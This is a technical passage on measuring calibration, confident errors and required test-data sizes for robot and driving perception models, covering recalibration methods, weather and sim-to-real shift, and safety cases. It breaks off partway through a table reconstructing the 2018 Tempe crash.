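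The evaluator should also break down misses by object size in pixels. A child nearby can have the same height in the image as an adult further away, and small boxes fail the IoU test more easily. Repeating the count with a looser test, such as an IoU of 0.1, shows how many of the missed small objects have a box that is only slightly out of place. Fully visible objects should be counted separately from partly hidden ones. Otherwise, an average that includes people in plain view could hide a high miss rate for people stepping out from between parked cars.

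None of these figures measures how long a miss lasts. Suppose 100 pedestrians are each visible for 20 frames, at ten frames per second, and the detector misses 200 of the 2,000 appearances. If it misses each pedestrian in two separate frames, tracking software can fill the gaps from the frames before and after. If it misses ten pedestrians in all 20 frames, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 metres while each of them goes undetected. Recall is 90% in both cases, and D-ECE could be the same.

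Misses, like wrong labels, tend to carry over from one frame to the next. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, only one in 100,000 five-frame sequences would be missed throughout. Evaluators should measure the actual runs of misses before relying on that figure.

To measure how long a detector misses an object, the evaluator needs video in which each object keeps the same identity from frame to frame. For each object, the useful figures are the longest run of missed frames while it was visible and its distance when the detector first found it. Short gaps can matter too. If the tracker ignores an object until it has been detected in three consecutive frames, it will never confirm an object that the detector misses in every third frame. The evaluator should therefore also record when the tracker first confirmed each object.

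Long misses are also the hardest for a robot to notice. Some warning systems that Miller and colleagues mention check for detections that are inconsistent over time or between two cameras. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame from both cameras, there is no inconsistency to find.

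## Recalibrating a classifier and testing it in new conditions

Engineers can often correct a classifier's confidences by recalibrating it, without retraining the network. They fit a small function on labelled images the network was not trained on, and the function replaces each confidence with a more accurate one. Recalibration helps A considerably but does almost nothing about B's confident errors, and a correction that works in one set of conditions can fail in another.

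### Three common corrections

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant T before the softmax or sigmoid step. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences and one below 1 raises them. Engineers choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on the recalibration data. With two classes, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s / T))

A score of 0 still gives 0.5, and a positive score stays positive, so no label changes at a threshold of 0.5. Precision, recall and F1 therefore stay the same at that threshold, but they can change at any other.

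Platt scaling uses two constants, a and b, in the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))). The constant b shifts every score in the same direction, so it can change labels. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the probability for the pedestrians that A misses would rise from 0.40 to 0.52, and A would find all 200.

Isotonic regression sorts the crops by pedestrian probability and fits a step function that never decreases. If the share of real pedestrians drops as the stated probability rises, the method merges the neighbouring groups and assigns them their average share. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data than the other two methods because each step may be fitted to only a few crops.

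An evaluator should fit the correction on data kept separate from the training and test images. A network is usually right about its training images, so a temperature fitted on them would be too low. Fitting on the test images would make the result look better than it is. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used four separate sets for a simulated racing car, with 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for fitting the correction, setting error bounds and testing. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so an evaluator should keep all the frames from a recording in the same set.

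### What temperature scaling does to A and B

A's 960 right answers have a confidence of 0.94, which corresponds to a score of 2.75, and its 40 errors have a confidence of 0.60, or a score of 0.405. The log loss at temperature T is therefore

0.96 × ln(1 + exp(−2.75 / T)) + 0.04 × ln(1 + exp(0.405 / T))

This is lowest at a temperature of about 0.50. For B, whose errors have a score of 4.60, the best temperature is about 1.06. In the table, each temperature is fitted and tested on the same 1,000 crops for simplicity.

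| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of right answers | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.931 |
| Confidence of errors | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Log loss | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| Brier score | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.082 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Errors at 0.9 or above | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

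Classifier A's confidence in its correct answers was too low, and recalibration mostly fixes that. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, A's total loss falls from 800 to 20, because A now assigns ordinary background a pedestrian probability of 0.004, below the stopping threshold of 0.020. Classifier B's loss stays at 1,800.

The correction also makes A more confident in its errors, because it applies one temperature to all 1,000 crops, most of which A classifies correctly. A robot that accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.65 would reject all 40 errors before the correction and accept all 40 after it. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold again after every recalibration.

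B is more confident when it misses a pedestrian than when it correctly labels background, and no order-preserving function g can reverse this. B gives the pedestrians it misses a score of 0.01 and ordinary background a score of 0.06, and g must keep g(0.01) at or below g(0.06). Likewise, g cannot make B less confident in its false alarms, at 0.99, than in its correctly labelled pedestrians, at 0.94. At best, g can make the two confidences in each comparison equal.

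Isotonic regression merges B's missed pedestrians with the background crops and gives them all a pedestrian probability of 20 / 800 = 0.025. It merges B's false alarms with the real pedestrians and gives them all a probability of 180 / 200 = 0.90. B is now perfectly calibrated on this data, with an ECE of 0, but all 40 errors still have a confidence of at least 0.9.

After any correction, the evaluator should measure the following again on the test set:

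- the confusion matrix, since Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change labels
- the confident-error rate and coverage, at a newly chosen cut
- log loss, the Brier score and ECE, which can move in different directions
- the AUROC for failure prediction
- the expected cost at the robot's own cost ratio.

### Does recalibration help to find errors?

With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the AUROC for failure prediction unchanged, at 1 for A and 0 for B. Isotonic regression raises B's AUROC to 0.66 because it gives lower confidence to "pedestrian" labels, which are wrong more often than "background" labels. This doesn't help a robot with a confidence threshold of 0.9, which still acts on every error.

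With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has raw scores of 3, 2.5 and −10, and another has 1.1, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.62 and 0.60, but at a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.73 and 0.82, which reverses their order. Such changes help if they move misclassified images below correctly classified ones, but minimising log loss does not directly optimise for this.

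Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for separating right predictions from wrong ones. Similarly, the 2026 method of Huang and colleagues deliberately gives up calibration to better separate right from wrong predictions. An evaluator should therefore treat calibration and failure prediction as separate goals and test both.

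### Classes absent from training

Recalibration data normally contain the same classes as the training data, so good results on them are weak evidence that the classifier will handle unfamiliar objects well. To check this, the evaluator leaves one class out of training, recalibration and the choice of threshold, then tests the finished classifier on that class. The Oxford experiment with unseen road signs used this design.

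On images of classes left out of training, a classifier that can only answer with a class it knows is always wrong, so its ECE equals its average confidence. The share of these images that the robot would accept at its confidence threshold is a more useful measure. It is best to leave out several classes in turn, because a class that closely resembles a familiar one is more likely to produce confident errors.

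If a classifier has a "background" class, evaluators need to decide before testing whether "background" is an acceptable answer for an unfamiliar object. That answer may be harmless for a new kind of litter bin on the pavement, but not for an animal in the road.

### Weather and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five models to detect cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset. They tested the models on 3,563 more clear images and then, without adapting them, on images from another dataset, ACDC: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The last column gives the relative fall in mAP, at an IoU of 0.5, between clear weather and night.

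| Detector | ECE, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Fall in mAP at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

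All three YOLO detectors had a lower ECE at night than in clear weather, although they lost more than half their mAP. The ECE does not count objects that a detector misses. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, so it missed almost two-thirds of the 829 people in the night images. Each of the three detectors found only five of the 22 trucks.

Mahin and colleagues interpret the low values to mean that YOLO's confidences are more reliable. They may be partly right, but they don't state the minimum score a box needed to be included in the calculation. If the minimum was very low, thousands of boxes with near-zero confidence that match nothing would lower the ECE towards 0, as the dummy boxes did in Oksuz and colleagues' experiment. DETR was also weak in clear weather, with an mAP of 0.28 compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, so its high ECE may reflect poor training as much as its design.

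The test also changed the streets, cameras and annotators along with the weather, because it used a new dataset. YOLO11m did slightly better in ACDC's fog than in BDD100K's clear weather. To isolate the effect of fog, an evaluator would need clear images from the same routes and cameras.

### Thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues tested whether a detector needs a different threshold in each kind of weather. They kept YOLOv8x unchanged and set a budget: it should miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image, on average. Their starting point is a method called conformal risk control. For n calibration images with an average miss rate R, it picks the highest threshold that satisfies

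n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The second term is a safety margin for small samples. The measured miss rate must be at most 19.4% with 128 images and at most 15.8% with 19. The method then guarantees that the miss rate stays within the budget on average for new images from the same conditions.

Taylor and colleagues used DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in bad weather, with 256 images in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in sand and 203 in snow. They split each group into random halves 200 times, setting thresholds on one half and testing on the other. Separate thresholds for each group kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in every group, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all weather led to a miss rate of 25.1% in fog and exceeded the allowed rate in 98% of the splits. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days led to 28% to 36% of objects being missed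 at night.

The method requires the car to identify the weather, but the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not detect fog reliably. YOLOv8x also missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at a minimum score of 0.001, so no threshold can meet a budget for missed objects below that level.

Their own proposal doesn't need a weather label. A second model, made of decision trees, estimates the probability that each box contains a real object. The system keeps the box if that probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. They fitted the second model on 21,831 BDD100K images containing 3.34 million detections. On 8,090 other BDD100K images, the model's ECE was only 0.11 percentage points.

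The same model was much less accurate on DAWN's fog images. With λ at 10, the confidence threshold is 9.1%, but 17% of the boxes with scores near it contained real objects. The model was underconfident there, so the system would discard boxes worth keeping. People often expect bad weather to make a detector overconfident, and ECE alone would not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

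Separate thresholds were necessary to keep the miss rate within the allowed limit in every kind of weather. They made almost no difference when the goal was to minimize the total cost of misses and false alarms, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. A version of λ with its own guarantee on misses is still only planned.

### From simulation to a real robot

Developers of search-and-rescue robots often rely on simulated images because photographs of real disaster sites are hard to get and label. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues) tested two existing perception models on 52 simulated images of a disaster-training arena and 72 photographs of the real arena.

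One model, a brain-inspired network called BCPNN, sorts patches of 64 by 64 pixels into ground, grass, gravel and wood. It was tested on 8,058 simulated patches and 11,413 real ones. The other model, a version of YOLOv8, labels individual pixels and leaves some blank. The researchers fitted all three corrections on 104 separate simulated images and applied them unchanged to the real images.

| Model and correction | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, simulated | Accuracy, real | ECE, real |
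|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN, none | 60.4% | 0.385 | 58.1% | 0.403 |
| BCPNN, temperature | 60.4% | 0.055 | 58.1% | 0.067 |
| BCPNN, Platt | 68.5% | 0.046 | 65.0% | 0.073 |
| BCPNN, isotonic | 68.9% | 0.044 | 66.7% | 0.071 |
| YOLOv8, none | 54.0% | 0.448 | 98.5% | 0.035 |
| YOLOv8, temperature | 54.0% | 0.201 | 98.5% | 0.642 |
| YOLOv8, Platt | 56.6% | 0.301 | 98.5% | 0.245 |
| YOLOv8, isotonic | 57.0% | 0.301 | 98.5% | 0.248 |

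For BCPNN, all three corrections carried over to the real arena. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also raised its accuracy, because they adjust each class separately and can change which class scores highest. BCPNN was extremely overconfident in both settings, with an average confidence of about 0.98 to 0.99, so the same large reduction in confidence worked in both.

The uncorrected YOLOv8 seems to do far better on real images, but it labelled only 1.0% of their pixels, compared with 6.0% in simulation. Its accuracy and ECE cover only about 0.3% of the real pixels, because only some of its classes matched the terrain labels. Almost all of its predictions on those pixels were correct and had a confidence near 1. The temperature fitted in simulation was 18.96, which would reduce a two-class confidence of 0.999 to 0.59. Applying it to these predictions made YOLOv8 drastically underconfident.

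This conflicts with Kuzucu and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression fitted on clear street scenes still reduced a detector's calibration error in synthetic fog. The results probably differ because the confidences changed by different amounts. Before relying on a correction fitted in another setting, an evaluator should compare the distribution of confidences in the two settings and test the correction on at least some labelled images from the new one.

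The rise in BCPNN's ECE from 0.385 to 0.403 could be due to chance. If every patch is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same photograph resemble each other, and when Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images, the interval widened to include zero (−0.022 to 0.059).

A further check, which comes close to an unseen-class test, added the patches that the main results leave out because no single terrain type covers most of the patch. This brought the number of real patches to 15,840 and raised the ECE to 0.567, because nearly all the added predictions counted as wrong while average confidence stayed at about 0.99. Some of those predictions may have been reasonable, since BCPNN also has a background output that the labels could not confirm.

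### Vision-language models as safety monitors

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three general-purpose models, Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA, could label a robot's situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The test used 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles. The correct labels came from distance and contact sensors: 24,996 frames were safe, 8,497 potentially unsafe and 1,419 unsafe. The researchers tried 96 configurations, giving each model between 2 and 32 recent frames, with or without data on the robot's motion and surroundings.

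The best accuracy was 73.4%, but labelling every frame "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No configuration correctly classified more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of the 1,419. With 32 frames and no other data, Qwen correctly classified 92% of the safe frames, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones.

For such a monitor, a confident "safe" in an unsafe situation is the main error to watch for, because nothing then prompts the robot to slow down. Farooq and colleagues measured the correlation between confidence and correctness over all frames. For Qwen, it was between 0.29 and 0.35 when the model had only images. For InternVL with 26 to 32 images, it was between −0.47 and −0.52, so InternVL tended to be more confident when it was wrong. B, whose confidences are reversed, is therefore less artificial than it looks, and temperature scaling is unlikely to fix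 such a model.

Even Qwen's positive correlation is only mildly reassuring. Most frames are safe, so a model that is confidently right about them can have a positive correlation while being confidently wrong about the few dangerous ones. The evaluator should count the unsafe frames labelled "safe" with confidence at or above the cut and divide by the total number of unsafe frames.

The models did better at giving early warnings. Farooq and colleagues counted any "potentially unsafe" answer before an unsafe event as a warning, and compared its timing with how long the robot needed to react and brake. InternVL with six images warned before 84 of 86 events. But when a useful warning had to fall within a five-second window, only 18 were on time, while 51 were too early and 15 too late.

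These counts leave out warnings that were not followed by an unsafe event. A monitor that always output "potentially unsafe" would warn before every event, and InternVL's accuracy in this configuration was only 54%. The evidence is weaker than Farooq and colleagues suggest when they conclude that general-purpose models can support early safety monitoring. Rudas and Kuzmenko, who tested similar models on images of people near a robot, were more cautious.

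### Reporting results by condition

An overall ECE can stay low while confident errors rise in one condition, because ECE pools predictions with similar confidence from all conditions. Suppose a classifier gives every crop a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time both by day and at night. After a software update, it is right 97% of the time by day but only 77% at night. If 9,000 of the 10,000 test crops are from daytime, errors at night rise from 50 to 230, but the total number of errors stays at 500 and the overall ECE is 0 both before and after the update.

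| After the update | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops tested | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Coverage at a cut of 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 77% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.02 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Confident-error rate | 3% | 23% | 5% |
| Pedestrians confidently missed | 54 of 1,800 | 90 of 200 | 144 of 2,000 |

A real report should have a column for each condition in which the robot will work, including combinations such as rain at night. It should give the number of separate recordings as well as the number of crops. For a detector, it should also give the number of objects with no box, and for a segmenter, the share of pixels labelled. Readers could have seen from those two figures that the ECE values for the YOLO models at night and in the real rescue arena were misleading. If the evaluator applied a correction, the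 table should show results with and without it.

### Bounds on calibration error

Some methods provide a statistical bound on the calibration error. Mao and colleagues predict the chance that a camera-controlled robot will be safe a set number of steps later, for example that a car will still be on the track. They first recalibrate the predictions, choosing from seven methods, and sort a separate validation set into bins with equal numbers of predictions. For each bin, they then:

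1. draw a random sample with replacement
2. calculate the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that really were safe
3. repeat this M times and sort the gaps from smallest to largest
4. take the gap at position 0.95 × (M + 1), rounded up, as the bound.

For another sample drawn in the same way, the gap should be within the bound at least 95% of the time. The average bound was 0.092 for the simulated racing car, 0.041 for a simulated pole balanced on a cart and 0.063 for a small physical car. On test data, the bounds held in 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of cases, respectively. If the racing car's predicted chance of staying on the track is 0.90, the average bound gives a range from 0.81 to 0.99.

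That range applies to a bin's average, not to individual predictions. B's cautious right answers and confident errors could cancel out within a bin, as they do in ECE, so the bound could be small even though every prediction at 0.99 was wrong. The guarantee also treats the validation set as fixed, and drawing more samples from that set doesn't show how far it differs from the situations the robot will encounter. The results on separate test data therefore matter more than the theorem.

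The theorem assumes that the validation cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. New weather, a new site or a worn camera can break that assumption. In a separate test, Mao and colleagues took 500 distorted images produced by their forecasting software and ran them through the network that classifies images as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, the share of unsafe images that the network classified as safe rose from 0.4% to 52.8%.

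They reduced this to 7.1% by adjusting the network slightly for each image, without labels, so that it gave confident and consistent answers to several altered copies of that image. Because this adjustment directly rewards confidence, an evaluator would need to recount confident errors after applying it.

Conformal prediction offers another guarantee, in which the classifier returns a set of classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. When Argüello Ron and colleagues applied the standard version to BCPNN, every set contained all five possible outputs, so the guarantee held but the sets were useless to the robot. On real images, an adaptive version produced sets that contained the right class 90.7% of the time, close to the 90% target, with an average of 3.5 classes per set. This version adjusts based on whether each set contained the right class, which a robot searching a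 collapsed building would rarely find out.

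## How much test data is needed to accept a classifier

Classifier A makes no confident errors on its 1,000 test crops, but its true confident-error rate may still be above 0. If the true rate is p and the crops are independent, the chance of no confident errors in n crops is (1 − p)ⁿ. A classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would make no confident errors on 1,000 crops 37% of the time.

### What a clean result supports

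To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the evaluator sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests would be clean, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and stated it for samples larger than 30.

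A's clean result is therefore consistent with a confident-error rate of up to 0.3%. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and sex groups in drug trials. Only 200 of the crops show pedestrians, so A could confidently miss up to 1.5% of pedestrians.

To support a claim that a classifier's rate of confident errors is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent cases without a confident error. If the claim is about missed pedestrians, all 30,000 must show pedestrians. A classifier with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail 26% of such tests by making at least one confident error. The evaluator can plan for this by allowing a few errors and testing more cases.

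| Confident errors allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

Allowing one error in 47,400 cases would let the same good classifier pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. The evaluator has to choose the row before testing. If the evaluator plans for 30,000 cases but adds 17,400 more after finding one error, a classifier with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

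An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that 95% limits chosen out of caution may backfire in later decisions. Suppose an old classifier made 2,000 confident errors in a million cases (0.2%) and a new one made none in 1,000. The old classifier looks better if we compare upper limits, which are 0.2% for the old and 0.3% for the new. But if every error rate was equally plausible for the new classifier before the test, there is an 86% chance that its rate is below 0.2%.

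### When the test finds errors

If the test finds some confident errors, the evaluator can calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For k errors in n cases, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. A spreadsheet gives both:

- lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1)
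- upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k)

B made 40 confident errors in 1,000 crops, a rate of 4.0% with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 5.4%. It confidently missed 20 of 200 pedestrians, a rate of 10.0% with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 15.0%.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images requires a paired test, because some images are hard for both. Suppose one version of a classifier makes 12 confident errors and another makes 20. McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one version makes a confident error. If ten images fooled both versions, two errors are unique to the first and ten to the second. If the versions were equally good, each of those 12 errors would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. If the versions had no errors in common, the split would be 12 to 20, and one at least that uneven would occur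 22% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers also need the number of shared errors to judge the difference.

### Frames from the same drive

All these calculations assume independent cases, but a classifier's errors tend to carry over from one video frame to the next. At ten frames per second, 30,000 frames are only 50 minutes of driving.

Bloomfield and colleagues quote figures from a pedestrian-tracking benchmark that suggest how strong this dependence can be. One tracker missed 24% of all pedestrian appearances, and it lost 21.9% of the people for more than 80% of their time in view. If each miss had been independent, hardly anyone would have been lost for that long, because each person was in view for an average of 240 frames.

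A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames per scene and r is the correlation between errors in the same scene. If the 30,000 frames come from 300 scenes of 100 frames each and r is 0.5, they are worth about 594 independent cases. A clean result would then support a rate below about 0.5%, not 0.01%.

When there are errors, resampling avoids having to estimate r. The evaluator:

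1. draws whole drives at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test
2. calculates the confident-error rate over all their crops
3. repeats this several thousand times
4. takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose B's crops came from 20 drives of 50 crops each, and all 40 confident errors came from one drive. The exact interval would still run from 2.9% to 5.4%, but resampling by drive gives 0 to 12%, because some resampled sets leave out that drive and others include it three times. If several drives share a cause of error, such as a dirty lens or the same street, the evaluator should resample those drives as one group. With only a few groups, even the resampled interval is likely to be too narrow.

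If the test set contains no confident errors, resampling can't show how uncertain that result is, because every resampled set would also contain none. The evaluator can instead apply the rule of three to the scenes. If none of the 300 scenes contains a confident error, the share of scenes with one could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Collecting rare cases on purpose

A random sample of ordinary driving contains few of the most dangerous situations. In an invented example where rainy nights make up 1% of use, about 100 of 10,000 random crops would come from rainy nights. The evaluator can collect more crops from dangerous situations and then weight the results for each condition by its share of ordinary use.

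| Condition | Share of use | Crops tested | Confident errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Dry night | 9% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.20% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 3,000 | 60 | 2.00% |

Pooling the crops gives a rate of 0.68%, but this describes the test set, not the robot's normal operation. Weighting each condition's rate by its share of use gives 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.09 × 0.20% + 0.01 × 2.00%, or 0.083%. The shares should come from records of normal operation because the result depends on them. If rainy nights made up 3% of use instead of 1%, and days 88% instead of 90%, the weighted rate would be 0.122%.

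The extra crops make the error rate for rainy nights much more precise, but they barely narrow the overall rate, because most of its uncertainty comes from the two daytime errors. Even with no errors in 4,000 daytime crops, the daytime error rate could be as high as 0.075%. An evaluator who needs a low upper limit on the overall error rate must therefore still test many ordinary cases. The weighting also fails if someone picked the images because an earlier version of the classifier got them wrong. Those images are harder than others from the same condition, and how often similar images occur in use is unknown.

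Simulation can supply situations that would be too dangerous to stage. Bloomfield and colleagues say it also gives control over the environment, makes tests repeatable and makes faults easier to trace. Its main drawback is unrealistic input, so the classifier may behave differently on a real street. A test track has real input and little risk to outsiders, but its results are harder to repeat. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest choosing what to simulate by injecting faults based on known incidents. Simulated cases belong in a separate row of the results unless the classifier performs similarly on real images of the same situations.

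### Thresholds chosen on the test data

The rule of three applies to a system that was fixed before the test. If the evaluator instead uses the test results to set a single confidence threshold, just above the most confident error in 1,000 predictions, the reported rate of confident errors is only slightly too low. The reported rate is 0, the expected rate on new images is about 0.1%, and the 0.3% limit still holds.

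Test results become more misleading as the evaluator uses the same test data to choose more thresholds. Suppose a ten-class classifier makes 100 test predictions for each class, and the evaluator sets a separate confidence threshold for each class just above its most confident error. For each class, the chance that a new prediction is a confident error is about 1 in 101, so the expected overall rate is about 1%. Yet the test again shows no confident errors in 1,000 predictions, which would seem to support a rate below 0.3%.

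Choosing among classifiers has a similar effect. If 20 classifiers each have a true rate of 0.3% and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 crops, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean result. The evaluator should therefore fix the classifier, the recalibration and every cut before opening the test set. If engineers retrain the classifier after studying its test errors, the next acceptance test needs new data.

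### Using evidence from before the test

Few developers can collect 30,000 independent encounters for every condition, let alone repeat the test after each update. Bloomfield and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which uses evidence from development and earlier trials. The evaluator states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and the method uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

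An evaluator with that belief would need about 8,300 clean cases to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. One who was only 10% sure would need about 57,000, more than the rule of three requires, because the method then starts from a 90% belief that the rate is too high. Most of the reduction in test cases therefore comes from the initial belief, which needs its own justification. Bloomfield and colleagues also think test results from earlier versions of a learned component probably can't be carried over, because nobody can explain well enough how the new version differs.

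Redundant sensors may also reduce the amount of test data needed. If five sensors fail independently and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. Similarly, if two classifiers each make a certain error once in 100 cases and fail independently, they would make it together once in 10,000 cases, and 300 cases without the error could support each individual rate. But independence is hard to show. An object missing from the training data could cause both classifiers to fail, and checking their joint failure rate directly would again take 30,000 cases.

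### A safety argument for classifier A

An error rate can justify accepting a classifier only as part of a larger argument. *Safe AI* (2022) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for the part of a safety case that covers perception, and notes that rigour is difficult to ensure when steps rest on informal reasoning.

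The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues break a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each. They also record "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or believe its opposite. The table applies this approach to the claim that a robot using A is safe from confident errors on city streets in daylight, with a limit of 0.1% on the remaining error rate.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
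|---|---|---|
| A rate of 0.1% is low enough | Hazard analysis | The analysis may leave out a hazard |
| A's rate is below 0.1% | No confident errors in 1,000 crops | This supports only 0.3%; 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases |
| The test crops represent the streets where the robot will work | Comparison with records of normal operation | The weather, camera or site may change |
| The robot has a safe fallback whenever confidence is below 0.9 | Tests of slowing down and taking another picture | There may be no time to slow down, and the new picture may be no clearer |
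| The robot runs the version that was tested | Software records | Retraining changes the errors and requires a new cut |

The argument fails at the second claim because there is too little test data. Changing A's design wouldn't fix this, although Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher found that ensembles and networks trained to output their own confidence could greatly reduce the remaining error with only a moderate loss of performance.

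The developer also needs to derive the limit in the first claim. As an invented example, suppose the developer will tolerate one collision from a confident miss per million hours, the robot meets five pedestrians in its path per hour, and one confident miss in ten leads to a collision. The highest acceptable rate of confident misses is then 0.000001 / (5 × 0.1), or 2 in a million encounters. A limit of 0.1% would be 500 times too high for this robot. Supporting the lower limit by testing alone would take 1.5 million independent encounters without a confident miss.

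The remaining error rate is based on the assumption in the fourth claim that rejected predictions do no harm because the robot has a safe fallback. Classifier A would need this fallback for 4% of crops, or once every 2.5 seconds on average at ten crops a second, and 10% of pedestrians would trigger it. A robot that stopped suddenly each time would be useless, and in traffic it could be dangerous.

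One way to support the fourth claim is to design the planner around the fallback. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the planner changes the robot's normal plan as little as possible while keeping a fallback that can reach a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps. The designer sets a bound on the perception error that counts as normal. Widening this bound makes ordinary motion more cautious but triggers the fallback less often. The robot is still unprotected from a confident error that doesn't trigger the fallback.

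### Standards and law

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that no published standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. ISO/PAS 21448, the predecessor of ISO 21448, covered hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a driver-assistance system encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. It offered no strict criteria for uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs.

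According to *Safe AI*, UL 4600 addresses assurance cases for autonomous vehicles with learned components. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with approaches that set high-level objectives and let the developer choose how to show that they are met.

These descriptions date from 2021 and 2022, so they don't settle whether any text in force today limits calibration error or confident errors. Before claiming compliance with ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 (on artificial intelligence in road vehicles), UL 4600 or the EU AI Act, an evaluator should check the current version for:

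- whether it applies to this kind of robot, and from what date
- what evidence it requires about perception performance and uncertainty
- whether it sets a number or leaves the developer to justify one
- who has to review the evidence.

A numerical limit would also need a definition of a case, since 0.1% of frames and 0.1% of pedestrians are very different requirements.

### What per-image scores miss: the Tempe crash

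On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
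| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

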